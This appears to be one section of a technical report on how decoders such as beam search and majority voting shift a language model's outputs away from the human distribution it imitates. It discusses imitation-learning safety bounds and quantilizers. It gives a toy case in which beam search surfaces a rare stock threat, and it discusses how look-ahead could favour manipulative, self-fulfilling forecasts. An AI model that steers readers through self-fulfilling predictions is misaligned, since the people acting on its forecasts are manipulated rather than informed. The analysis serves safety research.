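# Beam search, tree search and majority voting as hidden optimization in language model decoding

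## What does a decoder do to the distribution a model has learned from people?

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on text that people wrote, so its probabilities approximate how people would continue a text. A separate procedure, the decoder, turns these probabilities into the text that a user receives. The simplest decoder, independent sampling, draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Beam search, majority voting, tree of thoughts and Monte Carlo tree search instead build many partial or complete outputs, compare them by a selection rule, and return a winner. The rule may favour outputs that the model rates as probable, answers on which many candidates agree, or outputs that another program scores highly.

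Developers use such methods because the output they select is often better than a random sample from the model. But selection also changes how often each output reaches the user, even though the model's weights stay the same. This matters for safety because an old argument for building AI by imitation says that people rarely do terrible things, so a good imitator of people will rarely do them either. That argument relies on the imitator's output probabilities, which selection changes.

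### From tokens to whole outputs

In their survey, Gârbacea and Mei (2020), in *Neural Language Generation*, describe text generation as two steps: estimate a distribution over sentences from a body of text, then sample new sentences from it. The distribution comes from the chain rule of probability. For an output $x$ of $n$ tokens,

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for everything before token $i$, including the user's prompt. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the negative logarithm of these probabilities over the training texts, which is the same as making the human texts as probable as possible under the model.

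A model that predicts one token at a time assigns a probability to every complete output. These probabilities, as learned from human text and before any decoder selects among outputs, make up the imitated distribution. Independent sampling reproduces this distribution exactly. The decoder draws $x_1$ with probability $p(x_1)$, then $x_2$ with probability $p(x_2\mid x_1)$, and so on, and the product of these probabilities is $p(x)$, the probability of producing the complete output $x$. If the model gives a certain kind of threat a probability of one in a million, the threat will appear in about one in a million sampled outputs.

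Greedy decoding takes the most probable next token at every step instead of drawing one. It involves no randomness, so the same prompt yields the same output each time (ties aside). Temperature is a dial between the two. The decoder raises each next-token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales so that the results add up to 1:

$$p_T(x_i\mid x_{<i})=\frac{p(x_i\mid x_{<i})^{1/T}}{\sum_v p(v\mid x_{<i})^{1/T}}$$

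Temperature sampling at $T=1$ is independent sampling. Below 1, it favours tokens that were already probable, and as $T$ approaches 0 it becomes greedy decoding. Temperature acts on one token at a time, which differs from sharpening the distribution over whole outputs, though people often conflate the two.

In a toy model, a prompt has seven possible outputs. Six are different wordings of answer A, each with probability 0.1. The seventh is the only wording of answer B and has probability 0.4. The first token determines the answer, leading to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4. If it leads to A, the next token determines which of the six wordings follows, each with equal probability.

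Independent sampling gives A 60% of the time. Greedy decoding compares 0.6 with 0.4 at the first token, chooses A, and then faces a six-way tie among A's wordings. It returns the same wording every time, although that wording has a probability of only 0.1. B's wording has a probability of 0.4, which makes it the mode, the single most probable complete output. Greedy decoding misses the mode here because the first token's probability is the total for everything that can follow it. There is no neutral way to decide whether "the model's answer" is A, which comes up most often, or B, which has the most probable wording.

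### The argument from imitation

If the people a system imitates almost never do some harmful thing, and the system does what they would do equally often, it will almost never do that thing either. This is true even if nobody foresaw the harm and wrote a rule against it. Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend a strong version of this argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They examine six arguments, from Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hubinger and others, that an advanced imitator of humans would pose an extinction risk, and explain why they think each is mistaken.

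This is hard to make rigorous because mistakes compound. One odd action by the imitator can lead to a situation that the demonstrator (the person or policy it copies) would never have been in, so the imitator has no example to follow. Earlier theory mostly avoided this problem by assuming that the world restarts, as if a self-driving car could start again after each crash. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops that assumption. Its imitator keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each weighted by how well it has predicted the demonstrator so far. At every step, the imitator takes the candidates with the most weight, with a parameter α setting the cutoff, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These minima usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, the imitator defers to the demonstrator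 and learns from the result. It therefore takes an action on its own only if all the top candidates give that action some probability.

The main theorem, "Preserving Unlikeliness", bounds the probability of any bad event under the imitator, and the bound goes to zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator goes to zero. A second theorem shows that the imitator's requests for help taper off over time. Without the second theorem, the first would be trivial, because an imitator could match the demonstrator perfectly by always asking for help.

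The assumptions are heavy:

- The demonstrator's true policy must be on the imitator's list of candidates.
- The cut-off α must lie below the weight that the true policy had at the start, and the designers don't know that weight.
- The world has to respond to the action alone, regardless of who chose it.
- The demonstrator has to be on call.

Even then, the ceiling holds only for histories in which the true policy stays among the serious candidates, which a well-chosen α makes very likely. Cohen and colleagues name the list and the choice of α as the main weaknesses.

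The ceiling falls roughly with the cube of a logarithm, and its constants are enormous. With a single time step, two available actions, a starting weight of one in a hundred on the truth, and an α a thousand times smaller than that, the ceiling drops below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about $e^{-1{,}700{,}000}$. Results in practice can be much better than the worst case. In the paper's toy example, a travel agency has fussy clients who leave if the restaurant recommendations drift from their tastes. The imitator had about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left.

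An ordinary language model differs from this imitator in that it never asks for help and takes no minimum over candidates. The theorem shows that, under stated conditions, it can be proved that an imitator rarely does what the people it imitates rarely do. This gives some support to the general form of the argument, but very little to claims about any particular product.

No theorem of this type can rule out harms that were never rare among people, because imitation only keeps rare behaviour rare. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that people are not always benign, and that a model trained on their text should be expected to absorb malicious behaviour along with their reasoning, as well as human goals such as self-preservation and power-seeking. The concern is greater if the system can act faster, or at greater scale, than the people it learned from.

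After training current chat models to predict text, developers tune them by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high reward. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learners kept close to a purely predictive "base policy" by a penalty for diverging from it. So the distribution a chat model's decoder samples from is only partly human, even before any search begins. The argument from imitation applies directly to the base model, but it applies to the tuned model only to the extent that tuning has left the relevant probabilities unchanged.

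### How much selection can rarity survive?

Pure imitation limits what a model can achieve. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives the example of a model that predicts what a person would do, which is very unlikely to take over the world but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry problems, because both are rare in the base distribution. Prompting for an unusually capable person helps somewhat, but also raises the odds of bad outcomes. The next option is to draw many samples and choose among them.

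*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes research fellow Jessica Taylor's method for choosing actions while limiting the expected harm. A $q$-quantilizer starts with a distribution over actions, such as one weighted by how likely a human is to perform each. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the probability, and draws at random from what is left. A 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top 10%, and its expected harm is at most 10 times that of drawing from the original distribution. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the limit is 100 times.

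The factor arises because no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was, which Carey (2019) states as a lemma in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Removing the lower-scoring part of the distribution leaves a share $q$ of the probability, and rescaling that share to 1 multiplies each remaining action's probability by at most $1/q$. In the toy model, if the score prefers B and $q$ is 0.4, the probability of B rises from 40% to 100%, a factor of 2.5. The cap does not depend on the score, so it holds however wrong the score is.

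The cap protects well against harmful behaviour only if that behaviour is rare in the base distribution. Carey formalizes this by dividing what the designer wants into an explicit reward, which the system is given, and a hidden reward, which it is not. Suppose that the hidden reward is never positive and that human demonstrations lose at most $k$ on it on average. Then a $q$-quantilizer's expected total reward is at least its expected explicit reward minus $k/q$. The sign condition matters because, if hidden gains can also be large, they may offset large losses in the human average, and the quantilizer may keep the losses while discarding the gains. Carey proves that if the hidden reward has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

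Taylor also found that caps multiply when a system makes repeated decisions. If two choices each have a cap of 10, the pair has a cap of 100. After twenty such choices the cap is $10^{20}$, which constrains nothing. A language model can make hundreds of token choices in one answer, so a useful cap has to apply to the whole output.

Carey also ran quantilizers on three simulated control tasks in which the explicit reward was a poor stand-in for the real goal. On all three, they outperformed systems that maximized the explicit reward. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ also did substantially better than plain imitation on a hopping-robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theory guaranteed a minimum level of performance, so such a guarantee is evidently a poor guide to average performance.

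### Two measures and two bounds

Quantilizers are one kind of selection. To treat any decoder in the same terms, write $p(x)$ for the probability of output $x$ under independent sampling and $d(x)$ for its probability under the decoder. The density ratio is $d(x)/p(x)$: how many times likelier the decoder makes that output. The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) is the average logarithm of this ratio over the outputs that the decoder produces:

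$$\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,p)=\sum_x d(x)\log\frac{d(x)}{p(x)}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, and it is 0 for identical distributions. If the density ratio never exceeds $C$, the KL divergence can't exceed $\log C$, because it is an average of log ratios and an average can't exceed its largest term. However, a KL divergence of at most $\log C$ doesn't guarantee that the density ratio stays at or below $C$, which matters for safety.

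Now take an event $E$, meaning any set of outputs (say, all those that contain working instructions for some crime), and let its probability under sampling be ε. If the density ratio is at most $C$ everywhere, add up over the outputs in the event:

$$d(E)=\sum_{x\in E}d(x)\le C\sum_{x\in E}p(x)=C\varepsilon$$

The ratio bound limits how many times more likely a decoder can make any event than it was under the model. With a cap of 10, a one-in-a-million event becomes at worst a one-in-a-hundred-thousand event. A search with no cap can void this guarantee.

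Often only the KL divergence is available. Write δ for the event's probability under the decoder, and forget everything about an output except whether it belongs to $E$. Merging outputs in this way can never increase a KL divergence, so

$$\mathrm{KL}\ge\delta\log\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}+(1-\delta)\log\frac{1-\delta}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Expand the logarithms. The terms $\delta\log\delta+(1-\delta)\log(1-\delta)$ are the negative entropy of a coin with bias δ, which is never below $-\log 2$. The term $-(1-\delta)\log(1-\varepsilon)$ is never negative, so dropping it keeps the inequality true. What remains is $\mathrm{KL}\ge\delta\log(1/\varepsilon)-\log 2$, and therefore

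$$\delta\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\log 2}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

This KL bound is far weaker. Take the same one-in-a-million event and a KL divergence of $\log 10$, about 2.3 nats, which is the most that a ratio cap of 10 would permit. The bound comes to 22%. Nor is that an artefact of loose algebra. Consider a decoder that returns an output from $E$ one time in five and otherwise samples normally from the rest. It has a KL divergence of only 2.26 nats, while it has made the event 200,000 times likelier. An average of logarithms barely registers a huge ratio on a minority of outputs. To push the bound down to 1% at 2.3 nats, the event would need a starting probability of about $10^{-130}$. (For very small divergences the $\log 2$ is wasteful, and the two-outcome inequality above it gives a sharper answer.)

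Cohen and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on reinforcement learning, call a KL penalty a robust and "safety-conscious" way to stay near a base policy, because very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the base remain very unlikely. That is right if the divergence is small compared with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where ε is the probability of such an outcome under the base. At ordinary values of ε, this allows only a small divergence. They note that other measures do much worse. Total variation distance, for instance, measures only how much probability has moved, so shifting 1% onto something that people never do counts the same as shifting 1% between two harmless phrasings.

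Here is the toy model under three decoders:

| Decoder | Answer A | Answer B | Largest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 60% | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 1.15 | 0.02 |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 10 | 2.30 |

Greedy decoding always returns the same output, so the density ratio in its row is 1 divided by that output's probability. This ratio grows quickly with length. For a 200-token answer whose token probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.9, it is about 1.4 billion. Most of that can come from choosing one wording of the answer over others. If the seven outputs are grouped by answer, greedy decoding raises the probability of A by a factor of only 1.67, with a KL divergence of 0.51 nats. A large ratio on exact text means that safety isn't guaranteed, but finding out whether a bad event has become more likely requires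 checking the probability of that event.

In both bounds, ε is the event's probability under the *model*, which can differ from its probability among people. Cohen and colleagues show that a decoder can be close to a model that fits people well and still be infinitely far from people. In their example, a trusted person never takes a certain action, but the model gives it a tiny probability and the decoder simply samples from the model. Training hardly penalizes the model for that tiny probability, because maximizing the probability of human text mainly penalizes a model for missing what people do.

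In new situations, they argue, a careful predictor has to leave some probability on actions it has too little evidence to rule out. It leaves more on simple behaviours than on complicated ones, and "do whatever maximizes the reward" is simple. Their central theorem, for an idealized Bayesian imitator, shows that after an unprecedented event some policy earns nearly the maximum reward at a small KL divergence from the imitator, however safe the demonstrator was. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and that happens extremely slowly. When they tuned Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, by reinforcement learning, the results agreed with most of the argument; they describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic. The theorem concerns which policies exist near the imitator, whatever procedure finds them, so it applies to a decoder that searches for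 a high score as well as to training.

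## What does beam search select for?

Beam search selects an output that has high probability under the model compared with other outputs. It often returns text that the model would almost never produce by independent sampling, because even the most probable single output can have a tiny probability and look very different from most of what the model writes. Its output can therefore be unrepresentative of the imitated distribution, even though the search uses no outside score or vote.

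### The algorithm

Engineers have used beam search in language systems since the 1970s. The decoder maintains a list of partial outputs, the beam, which never holds more than $k$ of them. The number $k$ is the beam's width, and 5 is a common choice in machine translation. Each step goes as follows:

1. Extend every partial output in the beam by every token in the vocabulary. With a width of 5 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this makes 160,000 candidates.
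2. Score each candidate by its cumulative log-probability, which is the score of the partial output it came from plus the log-probability of the new token:

$$s(x_{1:t})=s(x_{1:t-1})+\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

3. Keep the $k$ candidates with the highest scores and discard the rest.

Beam search ranks all candidates together, so the next beam may contain several continuations of one partial output and none of another. The decoder never returns to a partial output it has discarded, however good the continuations would have been.

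In the toy model, a beam of width 1, which is greedy decoding, returns one of A's wordings. A beam of width 2 keeps the openings of both answers. At the next step the pool contains six wordings of A at 0.1 each and B's one wording at 0.4, so the decoder always returns B. The wider search finds the mode, but it reduces the frequency of A, the likelier answer, from 60% under sampling to zero.

A beam wide enough to hold every partial output would always find the mode. Such a beam is infeasible for a real model because the number of possible outputs multiplies by the vocabulary size with each token. A narrow beam is not guaranteed to find the mode, or even to come close.

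The decoder also needs a rule for stopping, and the name "beam search" is used for algorithms with different stopping rules. In the textbook version, finished outputs stay in the beam and compete with unfinished ones, and the search ends when all $k$ places hold finished outputs. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* that two widely used software libraries, Hugging Face Transformers and fairseq, instead move each finished output to a separate list, which frees its place in the beam. As soon as that list has $k$ entries, the libraries return the best of them and discard everything unfinished.

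The choice between the textbook and library versions of beam search can matter more than the decision to search at all. Kasai and colleagues used a single trained model to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and scored the results with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with human-written summaries. The textbook version scored 28.0, the library version 30.3, and plain greedy decoding 30.7. When they made the library version stop after half as many finished outputs, it scored 31.2. In translation, the textbook version scored slightly higher than the library version. The model and the beam width are therefore not enough to predict what users will receive.

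Most decoders correct for length because each extra token multiplies an output's probability by a number no greater than 1, which puts long outputs at a disadvantage. If a correct translation has 20 tokens, including the end marker, and each has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0008. An empty translation outranks it if the model assigns a probability of 0.001 to ending immediately. Developers either add a fixed reward per token to the log-probability or, more commonly, divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. After division, the correct translation scores −0.36 and the empty one, which consists of the end marker alone, scores −6.9. The decoder is then searching for outputs whose tokens are probable on average, rather than for the most probable output.

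### The mode is often a bad translation

Much of what is known about the mode comes from machine translation research between about 2017 and 2020. Researchers had already noticed that better search made translations worse, which they called the beam search curse, when Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne replaced beam search with an exact search for the most probable translation in 2019. *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) reports that this translation was the empty string in more than half of cases, and that the rate tends to fall for larger models but often remains considerable.

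Even a good model's most probable translation can be an error. A sentence can have thousands of acceptable translations, and a good model divides most of its probability among them. If each has a probability of one in ten thousand, an error with a probability of one in a thousand is the mode, even though the model makes it only about once in a thousand samples.

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) tested whether the fault lay with the models or with searching for the mode, which translation researchers call maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. They trained systems to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala. For sentences held out of the training data, they compared human translations with single samples from the model and with beam search outputs. They compared length, the frequencies of words and adjacent word pairs, and which words came before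 which others.

Samples were reasonably close to the human translations on most of these measures. Beam search outputs were usually too short, and they agreed least with the training data for nearly every measure and language pair. So the model had learned the statistics of human translation fairly well, but beam search didn't preserve them. This is a harmless example of the problem that worries someone who relies on the argument from imitation.

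Eikema and Aziz then drew 1,000 samples for each sentence to see how the model spread its probability. The table gives the range across language pairs. The first column is for sentences like those in the training data, and the other two are for separate test sets.

| | Held-out sentences, all pairs | Test sentences, English–German | Test sentences, Nepali and Sinhala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of total probability covered by the samples | 16.4–57.8% | 6.9–9.1% | 0.2–0.9% |
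| Sentences for which all 1,000 samples differed | 3.3–37.0% | 41.5–46.7% | 52.1–87.3% |
| Sentences whose beam search output was among the samples | 54.3–92.2% | 44.3–49.3% | 4.8–8.4% |

The last row gives a rough idea of the density ratios. An output with a probability of 0.3% would be missing from 1,000 samples only about 5% of the time. In the English–German tests, the beam search output was missing for more than half of the sentences, so most of the missing outputs must have been rarer than that. Beam search is deterministic, and it returned those outputs every time. For a typical sentence in this group, the decoder made its output at least 300 times likelier than it was under the model. (What this does to the KL divergence is a matter for the comparison of all the strategies.)

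The empty translation was also rare. It appeared at least once in 1,000 samples for between 7.2% and 29.1% of the held-out sentences, depending on the language pair, and in those cases it appeared 1.2 times on average. An output can therefore be a strong candidate for the mode and still appear about once in 1,000 samples.

A beam search output was still usually a better translation than a random sample, even though the outputs taken together were less like human translation. The width and the length correction had been chosen because they worked. Eikema and Aziz scored translations with METEOR, which measures similarity to a human reference. Averaged over all language pairs, beam search scored 29.4 on the held-out sentences and a single sample scored 25.9. On the test sets, the scores were 28.6 and 22.4.

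Developers know how to correct for length, but Eikema and Aziz list earlier findings that suggest length is not the whole problem. Ott and colleagues (2018) found that some "translations" in the training data were copies of the source sentence, and that wider beams returned such copies more often. Zhang and colleagues (2020) had people judge open-ended text of a fixed length, and found that quality rose with probability up to a point, then fell. Eldan Cohen and Christopher Beck (2019) found that wide beams often return translations with an unlikely opening and an almost deterministic continuation, and that these translations are of lower quality. The search keeps such an opening because the high probability of the later tokens makes up for it.

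These experiments mostly used translation systems, all from 2020 or earlier, so they don't show whether the most probable reply of a current chat model is degenerate in the same way. The problem may be rarer in chat models, because empty modes were less common in larger models and developers are unlikely to reward empty replies when they tune a chat model by reinforcement learning. But an open question has many more acceptable answers than a sentence has translations, which spreads the probability of good answers more thinly and makes it easier for a short stock reply to be the most probable. In 2022, Kasai and colleagues still described beam search as a dominant method for translation, summarization and image captioning, but this is little evidence of how chat products decode in 2026.

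### Why narrow beams work better than wide ones

If the mode is bad, beam search must work well because it fails to find it. Meister and colleagues measured translation quality at different beam widths on an English–French system, using BLEU, another score for overlap with a human translation. Plain beam search scored 36.42 at width 5, 36.30 at width 10, 32.83 at width 100 and 14.66 at width 500.

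The empty translation shows how this can happen. Suppose the end marker has a probability of 0.001 as the first token, and 60 other tokens are more likely. A beam of width 5 drops it immediately, but a beam of width 100 keeps it. Its score then stays the same because a finished output adds no more tokens, while the real translations lose probability with every word until they fall below it. The narrow beam does better because it discards the empty translation before being short becomes an advantage.

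Meister and colleagues turned this into a general account. They asked what objective beam search would be solving exactly, given that it solves the search for the mode so badly. Their answer uses surprisal, the negative log-probability of a token given the text before it, written $u_t$. For greedy decoding the objective is

$$\log p(x)-\lambda\sum_t\bigl(u_t(x_t)-\min_{v}u_t(v)\bigr)^2$$

The sum penalizes every token that was not the most probable one available. With $\lambda=0$, the objective is simply to find the mode. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the best output under the objective becomes the one that greedy decoding returns. An analogous penalty on sets of partial outputs gives beam search of any width.

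In the toy model, B's wording begins with a token of probability 0.4 when one of probability 0.6 was available. The surprisals differ by 0.41, so the penalty is about 0.16λ. A's wordings have no penalty, because each takes the likelier first token and then one of six equally likely tokens. B's log-probability is 1.39 higher than that of each A wording, so B wins when λ is below about 8.4. Above that, a wording of A wins.

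The theorem alone explains little, since an unlimited penalty for departing from the best local choice is greedy decoding under another description. Exact search can accept one very improbable token if the rest of the output is probable enough to make up for it. The penalty rules out such outputs, so those that remain tend to have no sharp spikes in surprisal. Meister and colleagues connect this to the uniform information density hypothesis in cognitive science, according to which speakers choosing between several ways to say something prefer the one that spreads information more evenly. For example, "the family that you cook for" is easier for the listener to process than "the family you cook for", because the optional "that" signals the clause before its content arrives.

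They tested the idea by running exact search with various penalties on uneven surprisal. As they strengthened the greedy penalty, exact search produced better translations, until their quality approached that of a well-tuned beam search. Translations with more even surprisal also had higher BLEU scores. When they added the penalties to beam search, BLEU stayed above 35 at a beam width of 500, whereas plain beam search fell to 14.66.

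But dividing by length, which has nothing to do with evenness, also kept the score above 35 at that width. And the two penalties that measured evenness most directly, through the variance of surprisal and the differences in surprisal between neighbouring tokens, did worst of the penalties Meister and colleagues tried. They suggest that this is because the other penalties also penalize high surprisal itself. Avoiding very improbable tokens may account for most of the benefit, with evenness as a by-product.

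This account, in which narrow beams produce human-like text, is in some tension with Eikema and Aziz's finding that beam search departs from human statistics, but both can be right. People may prefer sentences without spikes in surprisal, even though human writing as a whole contains plenty of improbable words. Eikema and Aziz cite a finding by Holtzman and colleagues (2020) that the tokens in beam search outputs are far more probable, under the model, than those in natural text. A reader may therefore find a single output natural, while statistics from a thousand outputs would show that people didn't write them.

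### Rare content with a fixed wording

Beam search scores each string separately and doesn't add up the probabilities of different strings that mean the same thing, so it favours content that the model words in only one way. Memorized text is the clearest example.

Language models can reproduce passages from their training data, sometimes with small differences such as punctuation. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) compared sampling and beam search as ways to estimate how probable such reproductions are. In one case, they gave Llama 2 7B, an open language model, 50 tokens from *The Great Gatsby* and looked for continuations within five token edits of the novel's next 50 tokens. They estimated from 10,000 samples that such continuations had a total probability of about 1%. A beam search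 of width 20, restricted to the 40 most probable tokens at each step, found outputs that accounted for 89.4% of that probability. The search took about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, but they found no match with 20 samples.

For a 50-token continuation to have a probability of at least 0.001, its tokens must have a geometric mean probability of about 0.87. It can depart from the model's first choice at no more than nine of the 50 positions. Beam search is good at finding continuations that stay this close to the model's first choices, while a randomly sampled continuation of an ordinary passage almost never does. Cooper and colleagues measured risk using the search's whole final list of up to 800 candidates. An ordinary beam search decoder returns only the first candidate, so a user would not necessarily have seen the passage.

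A made-up example shows how this could affect rare behaviour. A model spreads a probability of 0.99 evenly over 10,000 harmless replies, each four tokens long with ten equally likely choices per token. It gives the remaining 0.01 to a single stock threat, whose first token determines the rest. Independent sampling produces the threat about once in a hundred replies. But each harmless reply has a probability of only 0.000099, so the threat is the most likely single reply, about 100 times as likely as any other.

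With this model, beam search never outputs the threat at width 10 and always outputs it at width 11, although the threat has a probability of 1%. The ten harmless first tokens have probabilities of 0.099 each, and the threat's first token has a probability of 0.01. A beam of width 10 keeps only the harmless openings, while a beam of width 11 also keeps the threat. At the second token, the harmless openings split into a hundred sequences with probabilities of 0.0099 each. The threat stays at 0.01, so it moves into first place and remains there.

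Real models are much less tidy than this, and a narrow beam will usually drop an opening that is unlikely enough. That gives some protection, but it doesn't depend on whether the behaviour is harmful. A rare behaviour has an advantage in any search for probable strings if people word it in nearly the same way each time.

### Forecasts selected for what follows them

In each of these cases, beam search chose early tokens partly because of the tokens that could follow them. In 2019 a group of writers on AI alignment considered how this would affect a model that makes forecasts. Some forecasts affect the outcomes they predict. For example, a widely trusted forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on the bank. If the model has learned this, the text that follows such a forecast is easy to predict, because the forecast helps bring about what it describes.

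Suppose a model is writing a document and is about to forecast whether a bank will fail or survive, with a probability of 0.5 for each. After the forecast of failure, one continuation has a probability of 0.9, in which depositors read the forecast and withdraw their money, and the bank closes. After the forecast of survival, many different things could happen to the bank, and no continuation has a probability above 0.2.

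Independent sampling picks each forecast half of the time. A beam of width 2 keeps both forecasts and then compares the complete outputs. The failure forecast with its continuation scores $0.5\times0.9=0.45$, while the survival forecast scores at most $0.5\times0.2=0.10$. The decoder therefore forecasts failure every time, even though the model gives both forecasts equal probability and no rule favours bank failures. It selects the failure forecast because events would be more predictable after people read that forecast than after they read the survival forecast.

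Beam search can select failure even when the model considers it the less likely forecast. With these continuations, failure wins whenever its probability is above about 18%. The advantage compounds over longer continuations. If each token has probability 0.95 in the best continuation of one forecast and 0.8 in that of the other, the first gains a factor of about 5,400 after 50 tokens. A forecast that the model considered thousands of times less likely could therefore win, provided the beam was wide enough to keep it until it caught up. Dividing by length doesn't help, because the outputs are equally long.

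Byrnes (2019), in *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions*, gave an early version of the argument. He imagined asking an advanced predictive system to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is" and then feeding it journal articles about the material it named. Suppose that papers on pyrite tend to be strange and implausible, and papers on hematite clear and sensible. A system that looks ahead, whether explicitly as in beam search or in some less visible way, might name hematite because its papers are easier to predict. The search favors predictability in general. Self-fulfilling forecasts are one way to get it, but this example doesn't involve one. Byrnes later compared a forecast with 500 slightly different sequels to one with a single sequel. The forecast with a single sequel can give the most probable individual story even if the 500 sequels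 are more probable in total, which is the same problem as with A's wordings.

A commenter writing as interstice replied that the decoder is at fault and that sampling from the system's distribution would fix the problem. The system would then name pyrite with the probability it assigns to pyrite, whatever the articles are like. There are many possible confusing articles, and their probabilities add up to 1, just as those of the clear articles do. Byrnes accepted this for any system with a consistent probability distribution, but he still worried about systems that judge a handful of whole scenarios by how coherent they are, as people often do. Such a system might lower its rating of pyrite because pyrite leads to an implausible article, when it should have raised its rating of the article. Interstice thought consistent distributions were easy to get, since a model that predicts one token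 at a time has one automatically. This is a good answer for independent sampling from a language model, but beam search loses the model's consistency by comparing single strings.

John Maxwell (2019) was more optimistic. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* responds to Abram Demski's story about an imaginary prediction machine, the Predict-O-Matic, and argues that such a machine would not look for self-fulfilling forecasts by default. A stock analyst who is about to call a share overvalued may realize that publishing the column would lower the price, and may then look for a column that would still be true after publication. That search requires extra machinery that a plain predictor lacks. Maxwell offered the prize to the first person to explain clearly how this could go wrong.

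Maxwell later noticed that beam search could produce self-fulfilling predictions by accident. He imagined a predictor with a beam of a million partial stories, in which an important person asks another, highly trusted predictor for advice. Each story contains different advice. Given the adviser's record, stories in which the advice turns out to be wrong are improbable, so the search prunes them and leaves those in which giving the advice caused it to turn out right. This doesn't require the first predictor to be self-aware, only to predict that some forecaster is nearly always right.

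Demski describes such cases as a loss of myopia. A myopic predictor answers each question as accurately as it can, regardless of how the answer affects later questions. In his reply to Maxwell, Demski listed the loss of myopia first among things that could go wrong, and noted that it does not require the system to plan. Beam search fits this description well. The model's next-token probabilities may all be perfectly myopic, since training rewarded the model only for predicting the next token of a text that already existed, but the decoder adds look-ahead.

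In other replies, Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that the most probable outcome in a large space can be extremely untypical, so a sensible designer would have the machine sample anyway. But she also showed that sampling doesn't rule out self-fulfilling forecasts if the machine keeps learning from what happens. In her model there are two outcomes. If the machine forecasts A, then A happens 99% of the time and B happens 1% of the time. If it forecasts B, then B always happens. The machine estimates how often each outcome occurs without accounting for the effect of its own forecasts. If it forecasts B half of the time, B occurs 50.5% of the time, so the machine raises its estimate and forecasts B more often, which makes B more frequent still. It ends up always forecasting B, without any search.

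Lukas Finnveden distinguished between two ways of training the model. If developers train it on a fixed set of past events, its forecasts cannot change its training data. But if they have it forecast real events and then train it on the results, they select for forecasts that come true, including those that come true because the model made them. Maxwell agreed that the second method was closer to reinforcement learning and said he had meant the first. So sampling from a model with fixed weights solves the beam search version of the problem, but a model that keeps learning from the world needs another solution.

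Beam search can steer in this way only if two conditions hold. First, the search has to continue past the forecast, because if the decoder settles on the forecast before looking at any further text, that text cannot affect the choice. Byrnes suggested strictly limiting how far ahead a system may look in this way, and thought this would be easy to do when the designers know where the system interacts with the world. Second, the model has to represent the effects the forecast will have when people read it and act on it. If the model treats the forecast as a sentence in an old document that nobody in the story reads, a self-fulfilling forecast has no advantage in the search.

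An ordinary chat reply meets the first condition only in part. The search ends with the reply, so its scores can reflect the reply's description of what will happen next, but not anything that happens after the user reads it. If a forecast is followed by three confident paragraphs on its consequences, those paragraphs can affect whether beam search selects it, whereas a one-line forecast has no later text to score.

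The argument rests on thought experiments. Byrnes said he didn't know whether this selection happens in modern language models, and left the question as a "homework problem" to be settled by experiment. The closest evidence comes from translation, where Cohen and Beck found that wide beams selected unlikely openings because almost deterministic continuations followed them. The argument depends on the same mechanism, but a translation has no effect on the sentence it translates, so the finding cannot show that a decoder would select a forecast for its effect on the world.

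## What does majority voting select for?

Majority voting selects the answer that a model reaches most often, however the answer is worded. In the toy model it favours A, because the vote adds up the six wordings that beam search compares one at a time. The method uses agreement among the candidates in place of a reward model or other outside score.

### Counting answers instead of wordings

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the version that most later work builds on. It starts from chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples in the prompt lead the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The decoder then does the following:

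1. Sample $n$ outputs independently, each with its own reasoning and final answer.
2. Extract the final answers, for instance by taking the first number after "The answer is".
3. Count them and return the most common one.

With majority voting over 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM-540B solved 74.4% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 56.5% using greedy decoding. The much smaller UL2-20B improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. These results are old, but the method has changed little since.

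Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model gave to the whole output. On GSM8K, this cut PaLM's accuracy to 59.9%, close to the greedy result. Sampling already returns probable outputs more often, so the weights count probability twice, which may explain the drop. In the toy model, each of A's six wordings contributes $0.1\times0.1$ on average, for a total of 0.06, while B's one wording contributes $0.4\times0.4=0.16$. The weighted vote therefore tends towards B, as beam search does. When Wang and colleagues divided each log-probability by the output's length before weighting, the weights became nearly equal and accuracy recovered to 74.1%.

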